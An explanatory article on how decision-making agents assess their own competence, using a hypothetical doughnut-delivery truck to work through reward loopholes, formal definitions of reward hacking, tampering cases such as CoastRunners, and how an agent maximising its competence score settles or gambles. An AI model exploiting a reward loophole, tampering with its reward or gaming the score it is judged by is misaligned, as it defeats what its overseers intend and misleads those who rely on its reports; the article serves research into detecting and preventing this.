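# Reward loopholes and agents that optimise the competency standard instead of competence

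## How a decision-making agent rates its own competence

Competency self-assessment is a field of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies how an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a planning program, can estimate how well it will carry out a task and report that estimate to the person who decides whether to hand the task over. A dispatcher who sends out a driverless truck usually cannot inspect its planning software. The dispatcher also cannot judge the truck the way people judge one another, because machines succeed and fail in different ways. The truck's own estimate would help if it measured what the dispatcher cares about.

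Many decision-making agents choose their actions to maximise a reward, a number that a designer assigns to good and bad events as a stand-in for what the designer wants. An agent that computes whether it meets a standard of acceptable performance set by someone else may pass without being good at the task. The reward may have a loophole, the agent may be optimising the standard itself, or the standard may be set on the same reward scale and contain the same mistakes.

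Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) mention this risk in passing in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, which sets out a framework for self-assessment called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). A journal version followed in 2025 under the same title. The risk is easier to see once the reader knows how the framework works, so this section explains that first.

### The decision problem and the delivery truck

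FaMSeC starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of making a series of choices under uncertainty. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model and a reward function. The transition model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

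A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The return is the total reward over one run of the task. Because moves have random results, the same policy produces different returns on different runs, and a planner therefore works with the value function, the expected return from each state:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A solver is an algorithm that takes an MDP and produces a policy. Exact solvers such as value iteration work through every state and action, which is infeasible in large problems. Robots commonly use approximations instead, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the present state and picks the action that led to the best ones.

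Israelsen and colleagues use the running example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts. The truck crosses a road network to reach its destination, while a motorcycle gang moves through the same network and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is. Roadside sensors help locate the gang. A human dispatcher, who knows little about the software, can approve or cancel the trip before it starts. The agent is the software, not the vehicle, and the state is the positions of the truck and the gang.

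The nominal rewards are −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 if the truck reaches the goal uncaught. Ten steps on the road carry the same penalty as one capture. Israelsen and colleagues chose these values for illustration and say a designer can tune them to make the truck more or less cautious. The sums below assume that capture ends a run, that a run otherwise continues until delivery, and that future rewards are not discounted. Delivery after four steps on the road returns 1,000 − 400 = 600, and capture after two steps returns −200 − 1,000 = −1,200.

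### Competence, standards and indicators

Israelsen and colleagues define competence as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of an agent for it to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Competence therefore depends on the evaluator's expectations and on the context. For example, a truck that copes with a small road network in dry weather may fail on a large one in the heat. The definition covers both what the agent achieves and how it achieves it.

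The evaluator is whoever judges that competence. This may be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner, a city official, a separate monitoring program, or the agent itself, in which case the evaluation is a self-assessment. The evaluator needs a competency standard, which is a benchmark for outcomes or behaviour. For the truck, it might be an expected delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries, an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts, a number of police tickets, or a minimum expected reward. Only the minimum expected reward is in the units that the agent maximises.

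A competency indicator is a function that turns the margin between outcomes and standard into a number. The further the agent exceeds the standard, the higher the indicator; the further it falls short, the lower. FaMSeC has five of them:

- Alignment with user intent (I_A) concerns how faithfully the MDP, including its reward function, captures what the user wants.
- Model and data validity (I_M) concerns how well the agent's model of the world predicts what happens when it acts.
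- Solver quality (I_S) concerns how good the agent's policy is, given that the solver had to approximate.
- Expected outcome assessment (I_O) concerns how favourable the range of likely results is under the chosen policy.
- Historical performance and experience (I_H) draws on the record of past attempts at the same or similar tasks, including attempts by other agents.

Israelsen and colleagues work out detailed computations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. Their indicator for alignment with user intent, which should detect a badly written reward, is still largely a plan. They divide it into correctness, which is whether the preferences in the MDP match the user's, and coverage, which is whether the MDP contains everything relevant to the task. For correctness, they point to existing methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed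 behaviour. For coverage, they know of no technique that answers the basic questions. An agent can therefore currently calculate two fairly rigorous measures of how well it will do under its written reward, but has no comparable measure of whether that reward is right.

### Outcome assessment

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons why comparing the value function with a required minimum is not enough to judge an agent's competence. Checking a minimum for every state is laborious. The value function is an average, so it doesn't show how widely results vary or how bad the worst ones are. Reward scales are also arbitrary, because a designer can stretch or shift them without changing what the agent does, so an outsider can learn little from the value alone.

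Their alternative indicator draws on behavioural economics and finance. People tend to judge a result as a gain or a loss against some reference point, and they weigh gains and losses differently. The indicator therefore keeps the two separate until the last step of the computation.

1. Take the agent's policy as given and simulate many runs of the task in the agent's own model, recording a result z for each run. The result is usually the undiscounted return, though any quantity will do if more of it is better.
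2. Have the evaluator set a threshold z*, the least acceptable result.
3. Average the excess over the threshold across all runs, counting zero for runs that miss it. This is the upper partial moment, UPM.
4. Average the shortfall below the threshold across all runs, counting zero for runs that clear it. This is the lower partial moment, LPM.
5. Compute I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

The result ranges from −1 to 1. It is −1 when some runs fall short of the threshold and none exceed it, 1 when some exceed it and none fall short, and 0 when the gains and losses balance.

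One of the test cases in Israelsen and colleagues has two equally likely results, +25 and −5, and a threshold of 0, the break-even point. The excess is 25 in half the runs, so UPM = 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The shortfall is 5 in the other half, so LPM = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The indicator is (12.5 − 2.5) / (12.5 + 2.5) = 10/15, or 2/3. An evaluator who counted only successes and failures would have found even odds, so the positive score comes entirely from the gains being larger than the losses.

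In any single run, the excess minus the shortfall is z − z*. Averaged over all runs, UPM − LPM is the mean result minus the threshold, and UPM + LPM is the average distance from the threshold in either direction. So I_O is the mean margin divided by the mean absolute margin. In the example, the mean result is 10 and the average distance from zero is 15. The sign of I_O depends only on whether the mean result is above the threshold.

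In the delivery truck example, the competence rating depends heavily on where the evaluator sets z*. Suppose a policy delivers after four steps on the road in 80 per cent of runs, for a return of 600. In the other 20 per cent, the gang catches the truck after two steps, for a return of −1,200. The mean return is 240.

| Threshold z* | UPM | LPM | I_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 880 | 140 | 0.73 |
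| 0 | 480 | 240 | 0.33 |
| 240 | 288 | 288 | 0 |
| 300 | 240 | 300 | −0.11 |

The truck drives the same way in every row and has the same one-in-five chance of losing the cargo. A dispatcher who reads "0.73" and one who reads "−0.11" have only set different standards. The indicator ought to work this way, but the person who sets the threshold has to understand what it means. With the nominal rewards, z* = 0 happens to mean "as good as a clean delivery with ten steps on the road", which few dispatchers would guess. If a designer added 5 to both results in the +25 and −5 case, the ranking of policies would not change, but the indicator would jump from 2/3 to 1 if the threshold stayed at 0.

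A truck that clears the threshold in every run scores 1, whether it clears it by a single point or by a thousand. The formula therefore does not support Israelsen and colleagues' interpretation of a score of 1 as certainty that the agent will "vastly" exceed the standard. The scale's steepness is also adjustable. The general version raises UPM and LPM to a power k before combining them, so the case of +25 and −5 scores 0.67 with k = 1 and 0.92 with k = 2.

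Israelsen and colleagues call the ratio behind the indicator, UPM/LPM, a meta-utility. It measures how well the whole decision-making process serves the evaluator, and it is separate from the value function that the solver maximises. Ideally, they want a policy with a higher value to have a higher ratio too, but this does not always happen. Equal chances of +25 and −5 average 10 and score 2/3 on the indicator, while a guaranteed +1 averages 1 and scores 1. As long as the agent uses the indicator only for its report, as in FaMSeC, this disagreement is harmless and even informative, since a cautious evaluator may well prefer the guaranteed +1.

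### Solver quality

An agent may forecast poor results because the task is hard or because its plan is poor, and outcome assessment does not distinguish between the two. In one test run by Israelsen and colleagues, the solver stopped before its policy had converged, every simulated return fell below zero, and the outcome assessment score, I_O, was −1. The forecast was correct for that policy but misleading as a diagnosis, because a better policy performed much better on the same roads.

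In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) use the example of an athlete to explain the difference between solver quality (I_S) and outcome assessment (I_O). A very able player may know that the match is already lost, which is a case of high solver quality and a low outcome assessment. A weak and naive player may misjudge the match altogether, in which case the outcome assessment can't be trusted. I_O is only as reliable as the policy behind it, but I_S does not depend on I_O.

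To measure solver quality, the designer compares the agent's own candidate solver with a trusted solver, one with more time, memory or processing power than the truck can carry. The optimal policy would be the natural standard of comparison, but an agent that had it would not need to approximate. Running the trusted solver on every new road network would defeat the purpose, so the designer runs it offline on a sample of tasks and trains a statistical model to predict its returns on others. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks.

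The indicator depends on which solver has the higher mean return, how much the two distributions of returns overlap, and how large the gap between the means is relative to the whole range of returns seen in training. Overlap is measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Without the adjustment for range, two solvers with almost no random variation and mean returns of 1 and 2 would look completely different, even if returns across other tasks ran from −1,000 to 1,000. The score runs from 0 to 2, with 1 indicating parity. In a synthetic example, a candidate with a lower mean than the trusted solver scored 0.667 when the range of returns was 5, and 0.002 when it was 0.05.

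The printed formula for the score does not reproduce those figures. The 2024 text subtracts the candidate's mean from the trusted solver's, which would give a worse candidate a score above 1. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues subtracts the trusted solver's mean from the candidate's, and that order fits the figures. Both papers also divide the combined measure by 5 before compressing it onto the scale, but the tabulated values appear to require multiplying by 5.

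The tests with the truck varied how many moves ahead the solver searched. On a network of 13 junctions, with a trusted solver that looked 9 moves ahead, candidates that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about equally well, and those that looked 1 to 3 ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only the candidates with depths of 22 and 28 performed comparably. Depths that were sufficient for the small network were too shallow for the large one, a limit that a dispatcher would want to know about in advance. The candidate with a depth of 1 nevertheless scored 0.83 on the large network. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that solvers with middling depths looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, and that it lost reward at every step it delayed.

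Both solvers maximise the same written reward, so solver quality measures how well a solver collects that reward. A candidate that found a loophole the trusted solver had missed would score above 1.

### When a high score does not mean competence

People act on these reports. In an experiment described by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played the dispatcher and decided whether to authorise each delivery. They earned more for successful runs, with a heavy penalty for captures and a light one for cancelling. Those who received both the outcome assessment and the solver quality report did significantly better than the other groups. Misleading reports would have led the same people to worse decisions.

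FaMSeC has two safeguards against unwarranted confidence. Its indicators can be checked against one another, so low solver quality or a poor model casts doubt on a high outcome assessment. The competency standard also comes from outside the agent, so the agent cannot change it to suit itself. Israelsen and colleagues say this protection is limited, because most of the data behind the indicators still come from the agent's own version of the task. They warn that a designer could, in theory, build an agent that tries to "optimize" its competency as measured by the outside standard, or that meets the standard through a loophole in its reward function. This could also happen inadvertently if the standards rest only on rewards and the agent's reward function happens to favour them. They report no experiment on this.

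That short passage covers three different situations, and the differences affect who is at fault and what would help.

A reward loophole exists when the written reward function rewards behaviour that nobody intended. The delivery truck's nominal rewards contain one if capture ends the run. A clean delivery with n steps on the road returns 1,000 − 100n, which is below −1,000 once n exceeds 20, so on a long enough route, driving straight into the gang returns more than delivering the doughnuts. If the destination is at least 24 road steps away and a dispatcher would accept a clean delivery with 25, the dispatcher sets the threshold at 1,000 − 2,500 = −1,500. A truck that completes every trip with 24 road steps returns −1,400 each time and scores I_O = 1. A truck that surrenders after two steps returns −1,200 each time and also scores 1, and the surrendering truck maximises the return. The 2018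 paper by Israelsen and colleagues used an earlier version of the example, in which a vehicle escorts a VIP past a pursuer and the penalty is 1 per step instead of 100. The same loophole would need a route of more than 2,000 steps in that version. Whether a reward function has a loophole can thus depend on the length of the road, and a designer who tested only short trips would not have found this one. A more exact definition is needed to distinguish such a loophole from an ordinary modelling error and to determine when it amounts to reward hacking in the formal sense.

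The standard can also become the agent's objective. In FaMSeC as published, the solver chooses a policy first and the agent computes the indicator afterwards, only for the report, but the mathematics doesn't require that order. Israelsen and colleagues mention an early study that used outcome assessment to adapt and focus the training of simulated lunar rovers, with promising results. But a policy chosen for its I_O differs from one chosen for its expected return. Even with a flawless reward function, it would take the guaranteed +1 over the gamble that averages 10.

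In the remaining case, a designer writes a reward function, the solver maximises it, and an evaluator, for convenience, states the competency standard in units of the same reward. This can mislead even without a spectacular loophole or anyone training for the indicator. The nominal reward for the truck has no term for damaged doughnuts, so a truck that takes every corner too fast and arrives early with its doughnuts reduced to crumbs still earns a high return. It clears a threshold expressed in returns and reports high confidence, and the arithmetic is correct. The case of the surrendering truck also depended on a standard stated in units of reward. If the dispatcher had asked for a delivery rate of 80 per cent instead of a return of −1,500, the simulated runs would have shown a rate of zero.

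## What counts as a loophole in a reward function

Designers seldom have a reward function that expresses exactly what they want. Researchers call such a function the true or intended reward, and call the function the designer writes a proxy. A reward loophole is unintended behaviour that the proxy rewards. It counts as reward hacking only if it raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended one.

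A reward function can have a loophole that doesn't lead to hacking. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a small simulated world in which an agent should move a box upwards by stepping on arrows. In one version, a faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 extra points, and the agent scores highest by repeatedly using the down-arrows, which moves the box the wrong way. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 points and still move the box up. The extra points are a mistake in both versions, but they lead to hacking only in the first.

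### When surrender pays

Suppose again that capture ends the run and later rewards count in full, and suppose the gang is close enough for the delivery truck to surrender immediately, for a return of −1,000. Under the truck's nominal rewards, surrendering then earns a higher return than even a clean delivery if the route is longer than 20 steps.

Surrender can pay on shorter routes too if the attempt to deliver is risky. Let p be the probability of delivery after n steps, and suppose the gang otherwise catches the truck after m steps. The attempt then has an expected return of

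p(1,000 − 100n) + (1 − p)(−1,000 − 100m)

For routes of up to 20 steps, this beats −1,000 only if p is greater than m / (20 − n + m). With m = 5, the break-even points are:

| Steps to the destination | Probability of delivery at which surrender pays equally well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 18 | 71% |
| 20 | 100% |

A truck with a 45 per cent chance of completing a 15-step route would therefore hand over its doughnuts at the start. Israelsen and colleagues point out a milder effect of the same road penalty. A truck that evades the gang for a long time keeps losing points, so the best policy under the written reward takes more risks.

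The loophole also depends on how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, even driving around forever loses only 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000 points, the same as surrender, so delivery is better on a route of any length. With a discount factor of 0.95, surrender scores higher than delivery on routes of 22 steps or more. Without discounting, a larger penalty for capture raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If capture lost the agent 5,000 points, surrender would score higher on routes longer than 60 steps.

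### Faults that resemble a loophole

A dispatcher who learns that the gang has the doughnuts can't tell from that alone whether the reward was at fault, because the truck's model of the world may have been wrong. A truck that underestimates the speed of the motorcycles plans a delivery and forecasts a good return, then loses its cargo. The truck that surrenders forecasts a return of −1,000 and gets it, so a forecasting error doesn't explain its loss.

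*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the corresponding problem for models. The reward stays fixed, and a wrong model is exploitable if it makes one policy look better than another when the reverse is true in the real environment. For every such case, there is a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real environment. But a wrong model can't reproduce every reversal that a second reward function can cause. For example, if the reward depends only on the action, and the choice is between always taking one action and always taking another, no mistake about where the actions lead can change which policy earns more.

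A weak solver can also make a truck surrender. Suppose a solver adds up the rewards for only the next 12 steps. On a 15-step route, it counts a loss of 1,200 points for staying on the road and 1,000 for surrender, so the truck surrenders, although delivery would have returned −500. A longer search would correct this, but on a 25-step route it would still choose surrender, because delivery returns −1,500. A solver that looks only 5 steps ahead would keep the truck driving on both routes, so the designer might never discover the loophole.

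Luck affects single runs. A truck with an 80 per cent chance of delivery loses its cargo in one run out of five, even if its reward, model and solver are all sound. The truck can also succeed after a design assumption has failed, as in Israelsen and colleagues' example of the gang's motorcycles breaking down. Luck averages out over many runs, but the loophole makes the truck surrender whenever the route is long enough.

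Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward signal, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that holds the reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, another test world that Opryshko and colleagues use, an agent earns 1 point per step for diamonds and loses 1 for rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes rocks register as 10 points. The surrendering truck does not tamper, because the designer's own formula, correctly applied, gives it the higher return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function that accounts for the state of the sensors could penalise interfering with them.

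Loopholes are hard to catch by checking for broken assumptions. Some researchers have proposed that an agent should assess itself by listing the assumptions behind its design and testing whether each one holds. Israelsen and colleagues reply that an agent can find a loophole without breaking the design's logic or violating its assumptions. When the truck surrenders, the map may be correct, the sensors working and the gang moving as the model predicts. The design arguably did rely on a false assumption, that no route would be longer than 20 steps, but a designer who had thought of that would probably have changed the reward, so it is unlikely to be on the list.

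### Two early cases

The best-known loophole comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. According to the post's text in the AI Incident Database, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, but the agent went round in circles, hitting the same targets again and again.

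Google DeepMind (2020) classifies the points a boat earns for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are potential-based, meaning that each state has a score and the agent is rewarded for the change in score. Ignoring discounting, a boat that loops back to where it started would then gain nothing from the loop.

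In the other case, from 2017, a robot is supposed to stack blocks. If the reward measures the height of a block's bottom face, the agent may learn to flip the block over instead of stacking it, as Opryshko and colleagues recount.

### Rewards that no improvement can hack

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two reward functions, such as a written and an intended one, over a given set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

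J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means a policy change that raises the written return may leave the intended return unchanged but can never lower it.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A written reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher than another under it cleans at least as many rooms in total. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms.

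The robot has only eight possible plans. If an agent can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, unhackable pairs almost disappear, because expected return is linear in visit counts. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state (with later visits discounted if rewards are), and the expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. For example, the truck's expected return is 1,000 times the probability of delivery, minus 1,000 times the probability of capture, minus 100 times the expected number of steps.

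Suppose the truck's intended reward gives the same points for delivery and capture as the written one, but deducts only 10 points per step instead of 100. Turning a capture into a delivery adds 2,000 points under both functions, which offsets 20 extra steps on the road under the written reward and 200 under the intended one. Any policy change that adds deliveries this way, at between 20 and 200 extra steps each, will lower the written return and raise the intended one.

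On a 10-step route, a truck that leaves at once delivers in 80 per cent of runs and otherwise meets the gang after 5 steps. A truck that first waits 5 steps for the gang to move on delivers in 95 per cent of runs and otherwise meets the gang after 10 steps, including the wait. The expected written return is −300 for leaving at once and −575 for waiting, while the expected intended return is 510 for leaving at once and 752.5 for waiting. A truck that maximises the written reward therefore leaves too early.

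The same conflict arises for almost any two reward functions. We can treat them as vectors, a and b, in the space of visit counts, leaving out whatever contributes the same amount to every policy. If a policy takes every action with nonzero probability, small changes in those probabilities can move the visit counts slightly in any direction, including a/|a| − b/|b|. Moving in that direction raises the return under a in proportion to |a| − a·b/|b| and lowers the return under b in proportion to |b| − a·b/|a|. The argument fails only if the vectors point the same way, in which case both functions rank all policies identically, or if one vector is zero, in which case every policy earns the same return under that function.

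Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only exceptions when all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, are considered. Their abstract mentions only the constant reward, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the omission. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, adds no exceptions, because a policy can still be changed slightly in every direction.

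A finite set of policies does not allow small moves. Skalse and colleagues show that any reward function's arrow can be turned gradually until two policies are about to change places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, and a tie does not count as hacking, so the original and turned functions are unhackable but not equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal. The visit counts would lie on one line for a truck that could choose only between certain delivery and immediate surrender.

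A hackable reward function will also not necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an earlier study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of how language models learn from rewards. It finds that a wrong reward has a negligible effect if it applies only to outputs that the model rarely produces at the start. Rewarding a mediocre output too little can even speed up learning, because it stops the model from settling on that output.

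### Hacking relative to another policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too restrictive to describe the proxies people use in practice. They also don't want to count it as reward hacking when an agent maximises a function that was never a reasonable proxy, even if doing so lowers the intended return. Their definition would therefore exclude maximising the negative of the intended reward.

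Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A written reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower intended return than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The intended reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes in normal traffic. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. The intended return fell from −2.28 thousand under the base policy to −57.38 thousand.

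Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking without a base policy. In their definition, an update from policy π to policy π′ induces reward hacking if it raises the expected written return and lowers the expected intended return. They describe this as complementary to hackability, which is a property of a pair of reward functions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same condition as a sign of overoptimisation but warns that it can miss exploits that are present from the beginning.

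The surrendering truck shows how the three definitions differ. The returns below are for a 25-step route with an intended penalty of 10 points per step. In failed runs, the human driver loses the cargo after 12 steps.

| Policy | Expected written return | Expected intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Certain delivery | −1,500 | 750 |
| Immediate surrender | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Human driver who delivers in 80% of runs | −1,640 | 376 |
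| Lost truck, always caught after 30 steps | −4,000 | −1,300 |

Surrender scores higher than delivery under the written reward but lower under the intended one, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. The same pair is also hackable on the 10-step route, where the worst result was a truck that left too early. A designer therefore can't tell from hackability alone whether to expect surrender or an early departure.

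Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, surrender counts as hacking if the base policy is the human driver. Over the states and actions that the driver meets, the written and intended rewards have a correlation of 0.998, so the written reward looks like an excellent proxy. But optimising it leads to surrender, which lowers the intended return from 376 to −1,000. If the base policy is the lost truck, the correlation is perfect, but surrender raises the intended return by 300 points and so does not count as hacking.

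The definition by update has a similar weakness, because whether surrender counts as hacking depends on the policy it replaces. Switching from certain delivery to surrender raises the written return by 500 points and lowers the intended return by 1,750, so it counts as hacking. Switching from the lost truck to surrender raises both returns, so it does not. If the solver computes surrender from scratch, there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

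*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests a reference point that does not depend on choosing another policy for the agent. It calls performance detrimental if it is worse than what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. If a cancelled trip is worth 0, surrender is detrimental regardless of which policy came before it. This is probably the most natural comparison for a dispatcher who can cancel.

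*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking more simply, as a written reward for some state and action that is far higher than the intended reward. This definition would miss the surrendering truck, because none of the written rewards in that example is too high. The written and intended rewards are the same for delivery and capture, and the written reward for a step on the road is lower than the intended one. Surrendering scores higher because the written reward undervalues a long delivery.

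The simpler definition would also flag a reward that is too high by the same large amount for every output, even though, as Wahi points out, this error doesn't change their ranking. That is true if the constant is added to the total reward, but adding it at every step can change the ranking, as the truck's road charge does, when some runs are longer than others.

### An intention that nobody has written down

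All these definitions compare the written reward with an intended reward that nobody has in full. A sceptic could argue that a loophole is therefore just behaviour that someone dislikes afterwards, and that the surrendering truck did exactly what its designer asked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a similar gap between what users of AI agents want and what they type. Their intent includes requirements they never stated and alternatives they rejected without recording why. Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent measure of quality measures.

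One reply is that the written reward is imperfect evidence of the intention. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions inverse reward design, a method that infers the intended objective from the written reward and the context in which the agent trained. By this reasoning, if a designer tuned the truck's rewards on 10-step routes, those rewards are good evidence of what the designer wants on 10-step routes but very weak evidence for 25-step ones. Marklund and colleagues treat the intended reward as uncertain and assign probabilities to the possibilities, but they assume that people could specify their preferences if they had enough time. That assumption may be optimistic, since people may not have settled preferences about situations they have never considered.

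We can judge whether surrender is a loophole without knowing the complete intended reward, because showing that two reward functions are hackable only requires knowing how the designer would rank two policies. Israelsen and colleagues state in words that the truck should avoid the gang and reach its destination in good time, and surrendering does neither. They chose the reward values arbitrarily, so the penalty of 100 points per step is not evidence that they would rather lose the doughnuts than drive for 25 steps.

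The objection is stronger where the stated objectives conflict. On the 10-step route, leaving at once is faster but waiting is safer. If the designer's real penalty per step is c, the expected intended return is 600 − 9c for leaving at once and 900 − 14.75c for waiting, so waiting is better only if c is below about 52. A designer who has never thought about how much delay is acceptable to avoid losing a cargo may have no value of c in mind, so there may be no fact about whether leaving early is a loophole.

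## What an agent does when the competency standard becomes its objective

In FaMSeC, the agent uses its indicators only to inform the dispatcher. It does not "close the loop", as Israelsen and colleagues put it, by using them to improve its own performance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a similar limit in its Competency Aware Machine Learning programme when it asked contractors for ways to validate self-assessments by agents that did not use those assessments to do better at the task.

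A designer can train the agent on the indicator, so that a policy with a higher I_O earns a higher reward. The lunar-rover study that Israelsen and colleagues mention took a step towards this. Its outcome assessments showed promise in identifying which model parameters and operating conditions raised or lowered the rovers' expected performance during training.

Tuning can also make the competency standard the objective, though less visibly. Israelsen and colleagues call rewards "tuning knobs" that designers adjust until the agent behaves as they had in mind. A designer who keeps adjusting the rewards, the discount factor or the search depth until I_O looks good is optimising the indicator by hand. A dispatcher who compares software from five suppliers and buys the one with the highest score is doing the same. In both cases the agent may have no access to the score and no intention to raise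 it.

Choosing policies by score also favours those with lucky estimates. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs per task in some of their examples. A policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per run has about a 37 per cent chance of showing none in 1,000 simulated runs. Out of 20 such policies, about seven would show no disaster, and those seven would score a perfect 1 if all their results cleared the threshold.

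### Settling and gambling

The formula for I_O shows what an agent would do if it maximised the indicator. Since UPM − LPM equals the mean result minus the threshold, it follows that, whenever LPM is not zero,

UPM/LPM = 1 + (mean − z*) / LPM

I_O rises whenever this ratio rises, whatever the steepness k, so the policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

Kazemi, Schneeweis and Gupta (2003), in *Omega as a Performance Measure*, derived the same identity for investment funds. In finance the ratio is called Omega, and they show that it is essentially the price of a call option divided by the price of a put option. The call pays the excess over the threshold and the put pays the shortfall. (Israelsen and colleagues use the name Omega for a different ratio, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.)

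If the mean is above the threshold, the agent can raise the ratio by raising the mean or by shrinking the average shortfall. The ratio grows without limit as the shortfall approaches zero, so a policy that never misses the threshold beats every policy that sometimes does, however good the other policy's results are. All policies that never miss score 1, so the agent has no reason to do better and may settle just above the threshold.

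If the mean is below the threshold, the fraction is negative, and a larger average shortfall brings it closer to zero. The agent can then improve its score by gambling. A fair bet adds the same amount to UPM and LPM, which leaves the numerator of I_O unchanged and increases the denominator, so the score moves towards 0. An agent with equal chances of +5 and −25 and a threshold of 0 scores −0.67. If it also stakes 100 points on a fair coin toss, its mean stays at −10, but its score rises to −0.10.

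The table uses a threshold of 0 throughout. Its last column gives the score if the evaluator counts passes and failures but ignores their size.

| Possible results | Mean | I_O | Score if only passing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −1 for certain | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10% chance of +1, 90% chance of −50 | −44.9 | −0.996 | −0.8 |
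| 99% chance of +1, 1% chance of −199 | −1 | −0.34 | 0.98 |

An agent that maximises either score prefers a 90 per cent chance of losing 50 points to a certain loss of 1 point, because only the gamble can clear the threshold.

The delivery truck can show both kinds of behaviour. Suppose z* = 0 and the truck can choose between a safe route of nine steps, which always returns 100, and a shorter one. The shorter route returns 600 in 97 per cent of runs, but in the other 3 per cent the gang catches the truck after two steps, for a return of −1,200. The shorter route has a mean return of 546 but scores 0.88, while the safe route scores 1, so the truck takes the safe route. A cautious dispatcher might well agree with that choice. But if the shorter route were equally safe, both would score 1, and the truck could take more than twice as long as necessary without lowering its score.

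Suppose the dispatcher sets z* at 500, the safe route takes six steps and always returns 400, and the short cut succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The safe route scores −1. The short cut has a UPM of 10 and an LPM of 1,530, so it scores −0.987. A truck that maximises I_O therefore takes the short cut, even though it loses the doughnuts 90 per cent of the time and the safe route always delivers them.

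The score of −0.987 is still an accurate warning, and a dispatcher who reads it and cancels the trip loses nothing. The gamble does harm if the dispatcher has to send a truck anyway or picks the best-scoring policy available.

An agent can switch abruptly from caution to gambling as z* rises. The safe route scores 1 when z* is 399 and −1 when z* is 401. Investors face a similar problem. *Optimal VPPI strategy under Omega ratio with stochastic benchmark* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the portfolio with the highest Omega depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

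Israelsen and colleagues note that partial-moment ratios are computationally hard to use as objectives, although they are easy to apply to an existing policy. The obstacle is modest, because an agent can guess a value λ for the best achievable ratio and look for the policy that maximises UPM − λ·LPM. This objective is an ordinary expected reward as long as the state includes the points collected so far. The agent raises λ if the best policy scores above zero, lowers it if the policy scores below zero, and repeats the search until the score is zero.

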